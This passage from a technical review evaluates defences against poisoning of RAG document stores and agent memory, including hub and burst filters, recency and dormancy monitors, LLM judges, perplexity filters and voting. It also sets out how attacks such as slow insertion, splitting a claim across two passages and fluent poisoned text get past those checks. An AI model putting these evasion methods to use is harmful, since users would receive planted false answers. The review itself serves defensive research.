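The filter keeps M sample queries, called sentinels. For each sentinel q_j it stores τ_j, the similarity score of the document that currently ranks k-th. A new document d would enter that sentinel's top-k if it scored higher, and its hub score is the share of sentinels for which this happens:

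h(d) = (1/M) Σ_j 1[Sim(d, q_j) > τ_j],

where 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The filter quarantines documents whose score is above a threshold, which Pathak and Sharma set so that it flagged 1% of 5,000 harmless documents. With 5,571 sentinels, this meant that a document could reach the top ten for only about four of them. At this setting the filter caught every hub in the main test, where attackers could place a hub anywhere in the embedding space. It caught 91% on average when they had to produce actual text. It added about 3% to the time needed to store a document.

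The filter also flagged 86% of the 1,000 documents that the store's own queries retrieved most widely. Those documents made up only 1% of the store but accounted for most of the false alarms. At the retailer, they might include the general guide to returns. An operator who discarded every flagged document would lose some of the most useful ones, so someone would have to check where each came from.

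Hardly any questions retrieve a ticket about returning a five-month-old kettle, so it is the opposite of a hub and the filter would probably admit it. In the later study, a single document aimed at one query passed the filter for 51% of queries. The rate was 61% for queries far from the main body of questions and 38% for those close to it, so the filter is weakest on the poorly covered questions that an attacker is likely to choose anyway.

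### Similar documents that arrive together

The attack in the later study uses several documents aimed at one question. Each is relevant to too few sentinels to look like a hub. In a store of 100,000 documents, ten attack documents took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places, or 9.9 with the kind of approximate search index that large systems use. In smaller groups, each attack document took one place.

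Pathak and Sharma then wrote the poisoned documents as ordinary text and passed the retrieval results to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The filter admitted all ten poisoned documents, which filled all ten places in the results. The model repeated the planted claim for 88% of target questions, compared with none when the poisoned documents were absent.

Ten documents about one question tend to resemble each other, so an operator can compare each new document with the others in its batch. The burst statistic is a document's average similarity to the C most similar documents that arrived with it:

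b(d) = (1/C) Σ Sim(d, d′),

where the sum runs over those C documents. Legitimate bulk uploads can contain many similar documents too, so Pathak and Sharma set the threshold on uploads about a single topic, again at a 1% false-positive rate. The statistic caught the simplest version of the attack every time.

An attacker can respond by making the documents less alike while keeping them relevant to the question. Pathak and Sharma therefore added a second statistic, which measures the extent to which the documents in a batch would appear in the results for the same sentinels. With both statistics, the attacker still held 4.5 of the ten places on average. Allowing a false-positive rate of up to 10% did not reduce this number. The only setting that stopped the attack also flagged every legitimate upload that covered a single topic. In a second store, built from general web text, the attacker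 kept 7.8 places.

Holding fewer places does not necessarily defeat the attack. CorruptRAG usually succeeded with one text among five.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for similar signs, such as spikes in additions and near-duplicate documents from few sources. All these methods need several poisoned documents to fall within the same comparison. Pathak and Sharma demonstrated the problem for large stores that split their documents across several machines. If each machine checks only its own arrivals and receives at most one poisoned document, the burst statistic cannot detect the poisoned documents as a group.

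Spreading the documents over time has the same effect. If the retailer checks each night's import separately, an attacker who files one ticket a day never has two in the same batch. The retailer could compare new tickets with the whole past month, but ordinary tickets would then have more close neighbours too, so it would have to raise the similarity threshold for flagging them. Neither method helps against an attacker who files only one ticket.

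### A limit on what arrival data can show

Pathak and Sharma argue that better statistics of this kind would not solve the problem. Let A be the probability distribution of attack batches and B that of legitimate batches of the same size. The total variation distance TV(A, B) is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they never overlap. For any detector that uses only the embeddings of the new documents and a fixed set of sentinels,

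recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B),

where recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches.

The distance between A and B is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two, and a detector flagging a batch is one such event. Its probability is the recall if the batch comes from A and the false-positive rate if it comes from B, so these two rates can't differ by more than the distance. If the distance were 0.05, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 6% of attacks. Khilar's limit on detecting campaigns that behave like ordinary groups of users rests on the same reasoning.

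The inequality holds for any two distributions, so the argument depends on how small the distance is. To estimate it, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using every feature they could compute from the embeddings and sentinels. The classifier perfectly separated attacks from groups of documents in their natural positions in the store, including groups on niche topics. However, it did no better than chance at telling attacks from niche uploads in equally sparse regions of the embedding space. When they set it to a 1% false-positive rate on a mixture of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of these niche uploads.

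This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Pathak and Sharma constructed the comparable uploads themselves by taking groups of real documents and moving their embeddings to places where the filter would admit them. If real users rarely upload anything similar, a detector could do much better than 4.2%. The failure of one classifier also doesn't show that the distributions are the same, since a better one might find a difference. The result is a good reason not to rely on such filters, but the size of the problem in a particular store depends on what its users upload.

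The bound also leaves room for detectors with other information, such as the text itself or its source. Past queries are another possibility. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector for agent memory that compares each new record c with a rolling history H of users' queries:

s(c) = max Sim(c, q) over all q in H.

The method flags a record if its score s(c) is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for harmless records, because a poisoned record has to be close to the victim's question. But a helpful record is also close to the questions it answers. The query history helps only if someone has already asked a similar question, which may not be true of a rare kettle fault.

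### Waiting to see who retrieves a document

Retrievals give the operator information that was not available when a document arrived. Pathak and Sharma built a second detector that combines two measures. Recency is the share of a query's top-k results that entered the store within a recent period. Demand concentration measures how few distinct queries retrieve the same group of new documents. It helps distinguish poisoning from a product launch, which also brings many new documents. Many customers ask about a launched product, whereas hardly any question other than the target retrieves the poisoned documents.

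In the test, Pathak and Sharma attacked 300 target queries and added 300 groups of legitimate new documents. The detector caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate. It flagged none of the 714 harmless queries that retrieved legitimate new documents.

Zero false alarms in 714 queries is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. If the retailer's 100,000 customers ask 500,000 questions a day and a tenth of those questions retrieve mostly new documents, that rate could produce 200 false alarms a day. An analyst could probably sort these, since each alert would identify a question and a small group of documents.

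A larger problem is that demand takes time to appear. The study used a static snapshot of a store and a fixed collection of queries, so the detector could count demand without waiting. In a live system, when a new document is first retrieved, only one customer has retrieved it, whether or not it is poisoned.

Suppose an average of two different customer questions a week retrieve a new help article, arriving at random. The probability that exactly one question has retrieved it is 27% after a week, 7% after two weeks and 0.3% after four. To keep false alarms on such articles below 1%, the retailer would have to wait more than three weeks before treating a single question as suspicious. If the article was poisoned, the customer who asked that question would by then have had the false answer for some time. The retailer could instead have staff approve answers that rely mainly on new, untested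 documents, but many customers with questions about new products would then have to wait.

### Attacks that outlast the window

Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the detector would be weaker against popular targets, against attackers who add documents so slowly that the documents stop counting as recent, and against attackers who create demand for their own documents. They did not test any of these cases. Of these, slow insertion is the most relevant to a low-frequency attack.

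The table shows how many poisoned passages would still count as new when someone asks the target question, assuming the system retrieves all of them.

| Attack | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Ten documents in one day, question the next day | 10 | 10 |
| Ten documents, one a week, question the day after the last | 5 | 10 |
| Ten documents in one day, question 42 days later | 0 | 10 |
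| One document, question the next day | 1 | 1 |
| The false refund ticket, question 42 days later | 0 | 1 |

A longer window therefore helps against ten documents, but it also makes more harmless documents count as new. If the retailer's store holds a year's intake, or 1.2 million documents, a 30-day window covers 8% of them and a 90-day window covers 25%. If a document's age had no effect on retrieval, 35% of ordinary questions would retrieve at least one new document in their five passages with the 30-day window, and 76% would with the 90-day window. A single new passage would then be no reason for suspicion. Even with the 90-day window, only about one question in 1,000 would retrieve five new passages, except on topics where everything is new.

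The attacker does not control when customers ask the target question. If customers ask it at random, once a week on average, the chance that nobody asks within 30 days of the write is 1.4%. If they ask it once every 90 days on average, the chance is 72%. Waiting is therefore a realistic strategy mainly for rare questions. Fewer people receive a false answer to a rare question, but one false answer may be enough for the attacker if it concerns a large refund or a medical dose.

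If the detector looks for documents that only one query retrieves, an attacker could make the poisoned document look more popular by asking a few more questions that retrieve it, probably without alerting a timing monitor. The retailer could count distinct customers instead of distinct queries, but extra accounts can be easy to create.

If the attacker targets a popular question, real customers will be the ones asking it. But the poisoned document then has to compete with more documents, and more people see the false answer and may report it.

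Snapshots of the store also help show how old an entry is. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) tested an agent that could compare a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts, with a copy from before the attack. The agent noticed that a planted entry was recent and treated it as suspicious. This works only if the copy predates the poison, and legitimate new entries would also be missing from it.

### A deadline for unchecked documents

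With a recency window, a document becomes less suspicious just by staying in the store. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, propose a rule that works the other way. A new document becomes searchable at once, but only for a limited time T. If it has not passed a check by the deadline, the system hides it until it does. The time E for which people can retrieve an unchecked document then satisfies

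E ≤ T + δ,

where δ is the delay before the search system acts on the deadline. A separate scheduler enforces the deadline, so a backlog of checks does not extend it.

In tests with an overloaded checker, the deadline reduced the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. Checking every document before making it searchable reduced the number to zero, but clean documents then took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of 3 milliseconds. The deadline also hid clean documents still waiting for a check, typically for about five seconds.

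These tests covered seconds, not weeks, and used frequent queries about the target, so their numbers do not apply to the refund case. But the rule does not depend on the attacker's speed, because a ticket stays hidden until it passes a check. The retailer imports tickets only once a night, so it would lose little by checking them before publication.

The deadline no longer affects a document that has passed the check, so a lot depends on how accurate the check is. Xu and colleagues replayed an actual detector's decisions on 300 additions. The detector wrongly approved 38 poisoned documents, all of which were still searchable when the test ended, and wrongly rejected 29 clean ones.

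### Comparing sensitive and ordinary queries

Another approach ignores a document's age and examines which kinds of questions retrieve it. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, studied attacks that use two documents together and are meant to affect sensitive queries while staying out of the results for harmless ones. The query pattern differential, or QPD, measures this imbalance for a document d:

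QPD(d) = f_sensitive(d) / (f_sensitive(d) + f_benign(d)),

where the two terms are how often sensitive and benign queries retrieve the document. A value near one means that almost only sensitive queries do.

Thornton compared four detection methods on 96,561 Wikipedia articles and 67,941 questions and answers from a computer security forum, using the F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of alerts that are real) and equals one for a perfect detector. QPD scored highest on both datasets, with 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the security forum, but the second score is poor. Many legitimate documents on a security forum probably also answer sensitive questions, so the imbalance is a weaker sign of poisoning there.

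The reported operating points show what this would mean in practice. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, QPD found 16.7% of the poisoned documents on the security forum. One scan of 67,941 documents at that rate produces about 6.8 false alerts. If a single attack has placed two poisoned documents in the store, the scan finds 0.33 of them on average, and the share of alerts that are real is

0.33 / (0.33 + 6.8) ≈ 5%.

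On Wikipedia, with a recall of 66.7% and 9.7 false alerts, about 12% of alerts would be for poisoned documents. The F1 scores suggest better precision, probably because Thornton tested more poison at once. The F1 scores and recall are consistent with 18 poisoned documents per store, from nine attacks with two documents each. A store with one attack would contain a ninth as many poisoned documents among the same number of harmless ones.

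Thornton describes the 0.01% rate as one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, but the figure of 6.8 alerts a day comes from applying that rate to documents scanned once a day. If the retailer's assistant answered 500,000 questions a day from five passages each, it would make 2.5 million retrievals, and a rate of 0.01% per retrieval would produce 250 false alerts a day. Thornton does at least report how the detector performs at a fixed false-positive rate. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate for the threshold in use.

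QPD also needs enough retrievals to be meaningful. A document retrieved only once can score only zero or one. Suppose 1% of the retailer's questions are sensitive, spread evenly across 50,000 harmless documents that were each retrieved once last month. Then 500 of those documents would have the highest possible score. The retailer would also have to decide which questions are sensitive. Refund questions are among the most ordinary its assistant receives, so the retailer might not class them as sensitive, and the false ticket would then get a low score even after many retrievals.

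### Dormant documents that become active

Thornton also proposes an alert for documents that suddenly become popular after going unretrieved for a long time. This is better suited to detecting slow attacks than a recency window, because a document stands out more the longer it goes unretrieved. Thornton did not evaluate the method because doing so would require data from a system in long-term use.

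A rough calculation suggests that alerts based on dormancy would mostly be false alarms. Suppose the retailer has a million rarely used documents and the assistant retrieves each about once a year, at random times. If an alert fires whenever the assistant retrieves a document after at least 42 days of dormancy, there will be about 2,400 alerts a day. On 14 April, one of them would have been for the false refund ticket.

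The retailer could wait for a stronger pattern, such as three retrievals within a week after 42 quiet days. Random retrieval would then produce only about three false alerts a week. But this alert would have missed the first false promise of a refund and fired only if the assistant retrieved the ticket twice more within a week. Real demand is also less random than in this calculation. After Christmas, many customers return gifts at once, so the assistant would start retrieving many old documents about returns at the same time.

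An operator could combine the two approaches by giving more weight to a first retrieval if the document is unlike others on its topic, or if an answer based on it would cost the company money. If this second signal removed 99% of the harmless documents, a list of 2,400 candidates a day would shrink to about 24, few enough for an analyst to read.

### Retrieval logs from agents

Later work on agent memory shows that ordinary behaviour can easily match an attack pattern in the logs. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks in which a poisoned record makes an agent send information to an attacker. If the agent can get the attacker's address only by calling a logged memory tool, the log must show a retrieval before the message. All 289 successful attacks in the main control tests showed this order.

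Agents also look up an address before sending legitimate messages. In tests with 13 models, the pattern flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alerts would be real. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong withdrew that recommendation.

The pattern also disappears if the software around the agent retrieves memories and adds them to the context without a tool call, because a log of the agent's own actions then contains no retrieval. In a version of the MINJA attack, the pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks that used a logged tool and in none of the 141 where the software supplied the memory. An operator can avoid this gap by also logging the software's retrievals, which the OpenTelemetry standard supports.

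Leong examined the order of actions within a session, not changes in demand over weeks. No published study appears to have tested detection by recency, demand or dormancy on the retrieval logs of a live system, so the false-alarm rates of these methods in ordinary use are largely unknown.

### Combining keyword and vector search

Changing how the system ranks documents may stop some poison from being retrieved at all. Many systems combine the similarity of embeddings with a keyword score, which rewards documents that contain the words of the query. Thornton used the formula

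score(q, d) = α·v(q, d) + (1 − α)·b(q, d),

where v is the vector score, b is the keyword score, both scaled to between zero and one, and α sets the balance.

Both of the attack's documents reached the top five in 38% of 50 trials with vector search alone, but never with combined vector and keyword search, at any of three values of α. These attackers had prepared their documents only for vector search, so the keyword score lowered their ranking.

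Attackers who prepared for both kinds of search got both documents into the results in all 25 trials. Thornton reports their success rate as 20% to 44%, depending on α, and compares it with 38% for the original attack on vector search. But the 38% is the share of trials in which the system retrieved both documents, while the 20% to 44% also requires that harmless queries rarely retrieve them. By that stricter measure, the original attack succeeded 6% of the time.

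The prepared attackers therefore did better against combined search than the original ones did against vector search. But their task was easier, because their tests used a sample of 2,000 documents instead of 67,941, so they had fewer competitors. Thornton did not test the prepared attack against vector search alone, so the results do not show how much protection combined search gives against it.

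*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that combined search is a weak barrier to an attacker who knows the target question. The study added documents closely matched to each of 623 queries in two collections of scientific and medical texts. With five added documents per query, combined search placed at least one in the top ten for 100% of queries in one collection and 91% in the other. With one per query, the figures were 100% and 89%. The study measured only retrieval, so some of these documents might not have changed an answer.

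Sung and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects documents whose words overlap too much with the query. At its most lenient setting, it removed all the closely matched poison. But it also roughly halved search quality in the medical collection even without an attack, because legitimate answers can contain most of the words in a short query. In the scientific collection, where queries were longer, quality fell by only about 5%. When the attacker knew only four words of each query, the same setting still let poison into the top ten for 78% of queries in the scientific collection and 22% in the medical one.

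## Checking requests, passages and memory records by content

A content filter can act on a single item, however long the attacker waits before adding another. An operator can filter incoming requests, the records an agent is about to store, and the passages a retriever returns. Each filter depends on an assumption about what poison looks like or how much of it there is.

### Asking a model to judge requests

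The most direct check is to ask a second language model whether a request looks malicious. Dong and colleagues tried this against their own MINJA attack, with GPT-4o as the judge. They wrote a targeted instruction that described how the attack works on medical-records agents, and a general one that asked the judge to flag anything that might be risky.

| Agent and attack | Attacks flagged, targeted instruction | Attacks flagged, general instruction | Harmless queries flagged, general instruction |
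|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, swapped patients | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Medical records, swapped medicines | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Online shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| General question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The targeted instruction worked almost perfectly on the medical agent but not at all on the other two agents, so an operator would have to know the form of the attack in advance. Dong and colleagues report no false-alarm count for the instruction.

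With the general instruction, the judge caught some attacks on every dataset, but the strength of evidence from an alert varied greatly. For swapped medicines, it flagged 90% of attacks and 6% of harmless queries, so an alert provides ln(0.90/0.06), or about 2.7 nats of evidence. For swapped patients, it flagged 91% of attacks but also 68% of harmless queries, so an alert provides only about 0.3 nats. The results differed this much even though both datasets come from the same agent, so an operator could not assume that a judge tested on one hospital's questions would work on another's.

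The shopping agent's record of no false alarms in 50 cases also offers limited reassurance, because the true rate could be as high as about 6%. At that rate, the retailer's assistant would produce 30,000 false alarms a day if it received 500,000 questions. Checking only text being added to the document store would be more practical, since the same rate would produce about 200 false alarms a day from about 3,300 new documents.

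The last and shortest version of a MINJA query looks like an ordinary question, so a judge has nothing to detect. Catching the first and longest version would probably be enough to stop the attack, because the later versions rely on records the agent has already stored.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well judge requests more accurately, but it would still need the relevant facts. For example, nothing in the false refund ticket shows that it contradicts the retailer's policy, so a model could catch it only if the retailer also supplied that policy.

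### Trust scores for memory records

An agent can also check a record just before storing it. At that point it has the request, its own reasoning and the result, which is more information than a request filter has.

Sunil and colleagues built a defence of this kind for their medical-records agent. A guard model first screens the request and then examines the agent's output. Each candidate record receives a trust score between zero and one, based on whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question and whether the answer is correct. Further checks look for phrases typical of known attacks and can rerun the code in isolation. The agent stores only records with a high score. When retrieving records, it ranks them by both trust and similarity to the question.

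The defence was tested with 101 attack queries on two models. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate records, none of which scored above 0.4. Only two of the 23 came from attack queries, and the guard had probably stopped many of the other attack queries earlier. Rejecting every record kept poison out of the memory but left it empty, so the agent could not learn from past work.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates. Of these, 54 were malicious, about two-thirds of the resulting memory. A stricter threshold would not have kept them out, because all 82 accepted records scored exactly 1.0, while every rejected record scored 0.4 or less.

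In each run, the same model served as both agent and guard. This may explain the perfect scores, since an argument that misleads a model into accepting a false instruction is likely to mislead it again when it reviews the result. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score measured the model's confidence instead of the record's safety. A different model as guard might make different mistakes, but they did not test this.

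The scoring could also compare the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset. A working hospital would not have correct answers to compare against when doctors ask new questions.

Filtering records by their embeddings takes less compute, but it works only if malicious records sit apart from harmless ones in the embedding space. Dong and colleagues plotted the two together and found them too mixed for a similarity filter to separate.

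According to Sunil and colleagues, another defence, A-MemGuard, requires direct access to the agent's memory. An operator who rents an agent through another company's interface may not have that access.

### Trust that declines with age

Sunil and colleagues also made trust decline over time, reasoning that old information is more likely to be obsolete or corrupted. They hoped this would let a poisoned memory gradually recover, but neither run showed that happening. The first run had no stored records to remove, and in the second, a simulated retrieval filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 82 records.

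To see what such a rule could do over a longer period, suppose that trust halves every H days. A record with initial trust t then has, at age a, an effective trust of

t·2^(−a/H).

With H set to 90 days, a fully trusted record drops below a threshold of 0.5 after 90 days. The false refund ticket was 42 days old when the assistant retrieved it, so its trust would still have been 0.72. To exclude the ticket by then, the retailer would have to set H to 42 days or less. If the retailer's store holds documents added at a steady rate over a year, an H of 42 days would also exclude 88% of them.

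The rule is even less effective against an attacker who writes just before the victim uses the agent, as a MINJA attacker can, because the poisoned record is still fully trusted. The rule may also discard old records that are still correct and important, such as a penicillin allergy that a doctor recorded ten years ago.

Trusting records less as they age limits how long forgotten poison can cause harm. But this relies on poison being older than the records people need, while the recency-based detectors described earlier rely on poison being new. An operator who used both methods would distrust new and old documents alike, and would have to confirm sound records from time to time to keep them in use.

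### Perplexity and similarity filters

Once the retriever has selected its passages, a filter can examine them before the model answers. Many such filters use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text R with |R| words r₁, r₂ and so on, it is

PPL(R) = exp(−(1/|R|) Σ log p(r_i | earlier words)).

A perplexity of 28 means that the model's average uncertainty at each word equals that of a choice among 28 equally likely words. Garbled text has a high perplexity, and some early attacks produced it. The filter therefore relies on poison reading less naturally than ordinary documents.

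That assumption no longer held for the better attacks by 2025. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions with answers from Wikipedia, a perplexity filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%. Two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded 88% and 89% of the time without the filter, and 89% and 90% with it.

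Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a more detailed filter called RAGuard. An unrelated system from 2026, described below, has the same name. The 2025 RAGuard first retrieves more passages than the model needs, 15 instead of five in the tests. It splits each passage R into two parts, R₁ and R₂, and calculates f, the logarithm of perplexity, for each. It then computes three scores:

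PD(R) = f(R₁) − f(R₂),

PM(R) = max(f(R₁), f(R₂)),

TS(R) = Sim(E(Q), E(R)),

where E(Q) and E(R) are the embeddings of the question and the passage. An extreme PD, in either direction, suggests that one part is much less fluent than the other. A high PM catches passages in which both parts read badly, and a high TS catches passages that match the question suspiciously well. The filter takes its thresholds from 1,000 random passages, with 2.5% of them beyond each limit, and removes a passage if any score is too extreme. The model answers from the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

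With five PoisonedRAG texts for each of 100 questions, the filter removed 96.2% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions and 2.8% of the harmless ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it removed 94.1% of the poisoned passages and 9.9% of the harmless ones. Across five collections, the system answered at least 97% of the questions correctly.

False alarms at this stage are much less of a burden than alerts that an analyst has to read. Without an attack, the filter removed 4.3% of harmless passages on Natural Questions, or about two passages for every three questions, and lower-ranked passages took their place. A removal does harm only when the lost passage was the one with the answer. Cheng and colleagues report only a slight increase in running time, since the small model GPT-2 calculates the perplexities and the answering model still runs once. An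 operator could avoid even this extra work at question time by calculating perplexity once, when a document arrives.

However, the published results do not fit the published rule. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a version without PM flagged 40% of harmless passages on Natural Questions. The full filter removes everything that version removes, so its false-positive rate should be at least 40%, but the paper gives 2.8%. TS has a similar problem. The 15 best matches among 2.7 million passages should all be closer to the question than 97.5% of a random sample, so the rule as written would remove nearly everything the system retrieves. The tests probably used other thresholds, and other researchers should repeat them before anyone relies on these error rates.

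Cheng and colleagues also had people rewrite the poisoned texts to resemble clean ones, and the filter then caught 98.3% of them on Natural Questions, more than before. This is hard to explain, because two of the filter's three scores measure fluency, so natural rewriting should have made the poison harder to detect.

### How filters fare against newer attacks

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tests a fluent attack that uses one poisoned document per question and keeps its perplexity close to normal. These documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for harmless ones. A filter with a threshold of 50 caught only 8.7% of the poisoned documents. Just under 5% of harmless documents exceed the same threshold, so an alert provides only about 0.6 nats of evidence that a document is poisoned. The same filter caught 94.2% of the documents from Joint-GCG, an older attack that produces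 less natural text. Two detectors more elaborate than this filter caught 32% and 34% of the new attack's documents.

Human readers did little better. Ten people with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents. By their combined ratings, 14.7% of the new attack's documents counted as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 7.3% of harmless documents. The difference between the new attack's documents and harmless ones was not statistically significant. But the readers judged the documents only by impression, without checking whether the claims were true.

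An attacker can also avoid stating the false claim in any single passage. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that uses two passages that look harmless separately but lead the model to a false conclusion when read together. They placed both among ten retrieved passages and tried five filters. The table gives attack success rates with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the answering model. MS MARCO is a collection of web pages.

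| Filter | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | InceptionRAG, Natural Questions | InceptionRAG, HotpotQA | InceptionRAG, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| AVFilter | 16.7% | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| MIS | 20.1% | 56.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% |
| RAGForensics | 9.2% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| FilterRAG | 3.4% | 40.6% | 15.3% | 57.0% |
| RAGDefender | 1.0% | 28.9% | 24.4% | 42.3% |

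AVFilter checks for passages that attract an unusual amount of the model's attention, and FilterRAG checks for an unusual density of keywords. MIS checks for contradictions between passages, and RAGForensics uses a language model to judge the passages. Most of these signals are weaker when the false claim is split across two passages. These four filters and RAGDefender still reduced the success of this attack, RAGDefender by about half or more, but the remaining success rates are too high for a system that gives medical or financial answers.

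The attack also worked better on stronger models. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B, probably because the smaller model often failed to connect the two passages. A newer model may be better at spotting suspicious text, but it may also be better at drawing the attacker's conclusion when it answers questions.

### Answering from each passage separately

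A defender can accept that some poisoned passages will get through and limit how much any one passage can influence the answer. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, for example by a vote. An instruction in one passage to ignore the others has no effect, because the model never receives the passages together.

Let g be the number of retrieved passages that lead the model to the correct answer, and p the number that lead it to the attacker's answer. The correct answer wins the vote only if

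g > p.

People often call the requirement a minority assumption, meaning that fewer than half of the k retrieved passages are poisoned. That is enough only if all the other passages produce the correct answer. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, most searches on Natural Questions returned only one passage with the correct answer. In such a search, one poisoned passage among five gets as many votes as the correct answer.

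This helps explain why voting gives only partial protection. In that benchmark, RobustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 31%, and cut the rates of the two CorruptRAG versions from 88% and 89% to 26% and 25%. However, the system answered only 43% to 46% of the targeted questions correctly. Qian tested a similar vote against a single poisoned document per question, and the attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2%. The poisoned document reached the top five for 76.8% of questions, so the attack still succeeded on about half of the questions where the document had a vote.

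Voting also reduces accuracy when there is nothing to defend against. One attack in the benchmark, Phantom, had no effect on an undefended system, which answered 99% of the questions correctly. With RobustRAG, accuracy fell to 84%, mostly because the system declined to answer 14% of the time. The loss is greater on questions that require several documents. Zhang and colleagues found that generating separate answers consistently weakened their InceptionRAG attack, because the model never combined the two passages, but voting also markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA. The retailer would have the same problem if a decision about a faulty kettle required both the returns policy and the warranty terms.

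Voting over more passages takes more computation. In Qian's tests, voting over five passages took five times as long as a normal answer. Voting over ten took ten times as long and reduced the attack's success rate further, to 31.4%. Combining keyword and vector search, a second model that reranks the results, and a vote over five passages reduced it to 25.6% and took six times as long as a normal answer.

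### Removing the passage with the most influence

The RAGuard of 2026 takes a different approach. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, assume that a poisoned passage has to change the answer to do harm, so they measure how much each passage changes it. The system first answers from all k passages. It then answers again k times, leaving out a different passage each time, and gives passage i the score

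A_i = (1 − s_i) + λ·max(0, ΔH_i).

Here s_i is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i. ΔH_i is how much the model's uncertainty falls when passage i is left out, and λ (0.5 in the tests) sets the weight of this second term. The system removes the passage with the highest score.

With five passages, this takes six answers instead of one, and with ten it takes eleven. An operator who runs the model locally can generate the extra answers in parallel, which cuts the wait to about that of two answers. With five passages, the total computation is still six times as high, and an operator who pays per request for a commercial model would pay for all six.

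On Natural Questions, attack success fell from 10.1% to zero with 10% of the data poisoned, and it also fell to zero with 30% poisoned. Another layer of the system, a retriever trained on examples of poison to rank it lower, was much less effective by itself. It left an attack success rate of 7.2% at 10% poisoning, and at 5% poisoning it did worse than the ordinary retriever, with a success rate of 9.1% compared with 6.1%.

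These attacks were weak, as at most about a tenth succeeded without any defence. Each test condition also had only 33 to 190 questions that could be attacked. Zero successes in 33 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%, and zero in 190 with up to about 1.6%. Kumar and colleagues call testing the system against PoisonedRAG a priority but have not yet done it. The retriever was also poor, since at 10% poisoning it ranked the correct passage in the top five for only 26% to 32% of questions, before the filter removed anything.

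Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses a false claim when two passages make it. Leaving out either passage doesn't change the answer, so neither gets a high score. The researchers suggest removing passages one at a time and repeating the test, but have not published results for this.

A genuine passage can also have the most influence on the answer. Suppose the retailer offers free repairs for kettles that fail within the warranty period, but only one article mentions this. Without that article, the assistant would apply the general rule and refuse to help. The article changes the answer more than any other passage, so the filter might remove it. In the test with 30% poisoning, the filter reduced the share of questions with the correct passage in the top five from 31.8% to 27.4%.

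### When poison is not a minority

The 2025 RAGuard also relies on a form of the minority assumption. It retrieves 15 passages instead of five to dilute any poisoned ones, but its accuracy in the tests began to fall when an attacker added more than seven texts per question. Most questions had no more than five relevant clean texts, so a longer list mainly added passages that did not help.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its passages are harmless. With ρ as the poisoned share of the store and β as the chance that a poisoned text passes the filters, they state that accuracy is at least

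1 − e^(−ck), where c = ⅓·(½ − ρβ)²·ρβ.

This guarantee is very weak. The largest possible value of c is 1/162, so with five passages the guaranteed accuracy is only about 3%. The cause appears to be an algebra error in the proof, which multiplies by ρβ where it should divide. Correcting the algebra would not solve the more basic problem that the proof treats the poisoned share of the whole store as the chance of retrieving poison. In the PoisonedRAG attack, the two are very different.

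The assumption is safer when a topic has more genuine documents. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues added correct passages to Natural Questions and used no filter. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a moderate number of added passages and to 3% with a large number. The success rate of the stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and 20%, respectively.

These content checks assume that poisoned passages are a minority of those retrieved. That is most likely to be true when an attacker adds only one document, which is also when rate limits and timing monitors have the least evidence, so the checks cover part of what those monitors miss. An attacker would need at least four poisoned passages to outvote three correct ones, and that would give other detectors more evidence. But two matching documents are enough to hide from the influence test in the 2026 RAGuard,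 and an attacker could add them a month apart from separate accounts. If no genuine document covers a topic, one poisoned document is enough to win a vote.

### Comparing claims with an official record

Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing a record's claim with a trusted database that nobody can alter. This check does not depend on how the poison reads or how much of it the system retrieves. A memory containing the false claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's file would fail it, however confident the model was. They propose this as future work and have not tested it.

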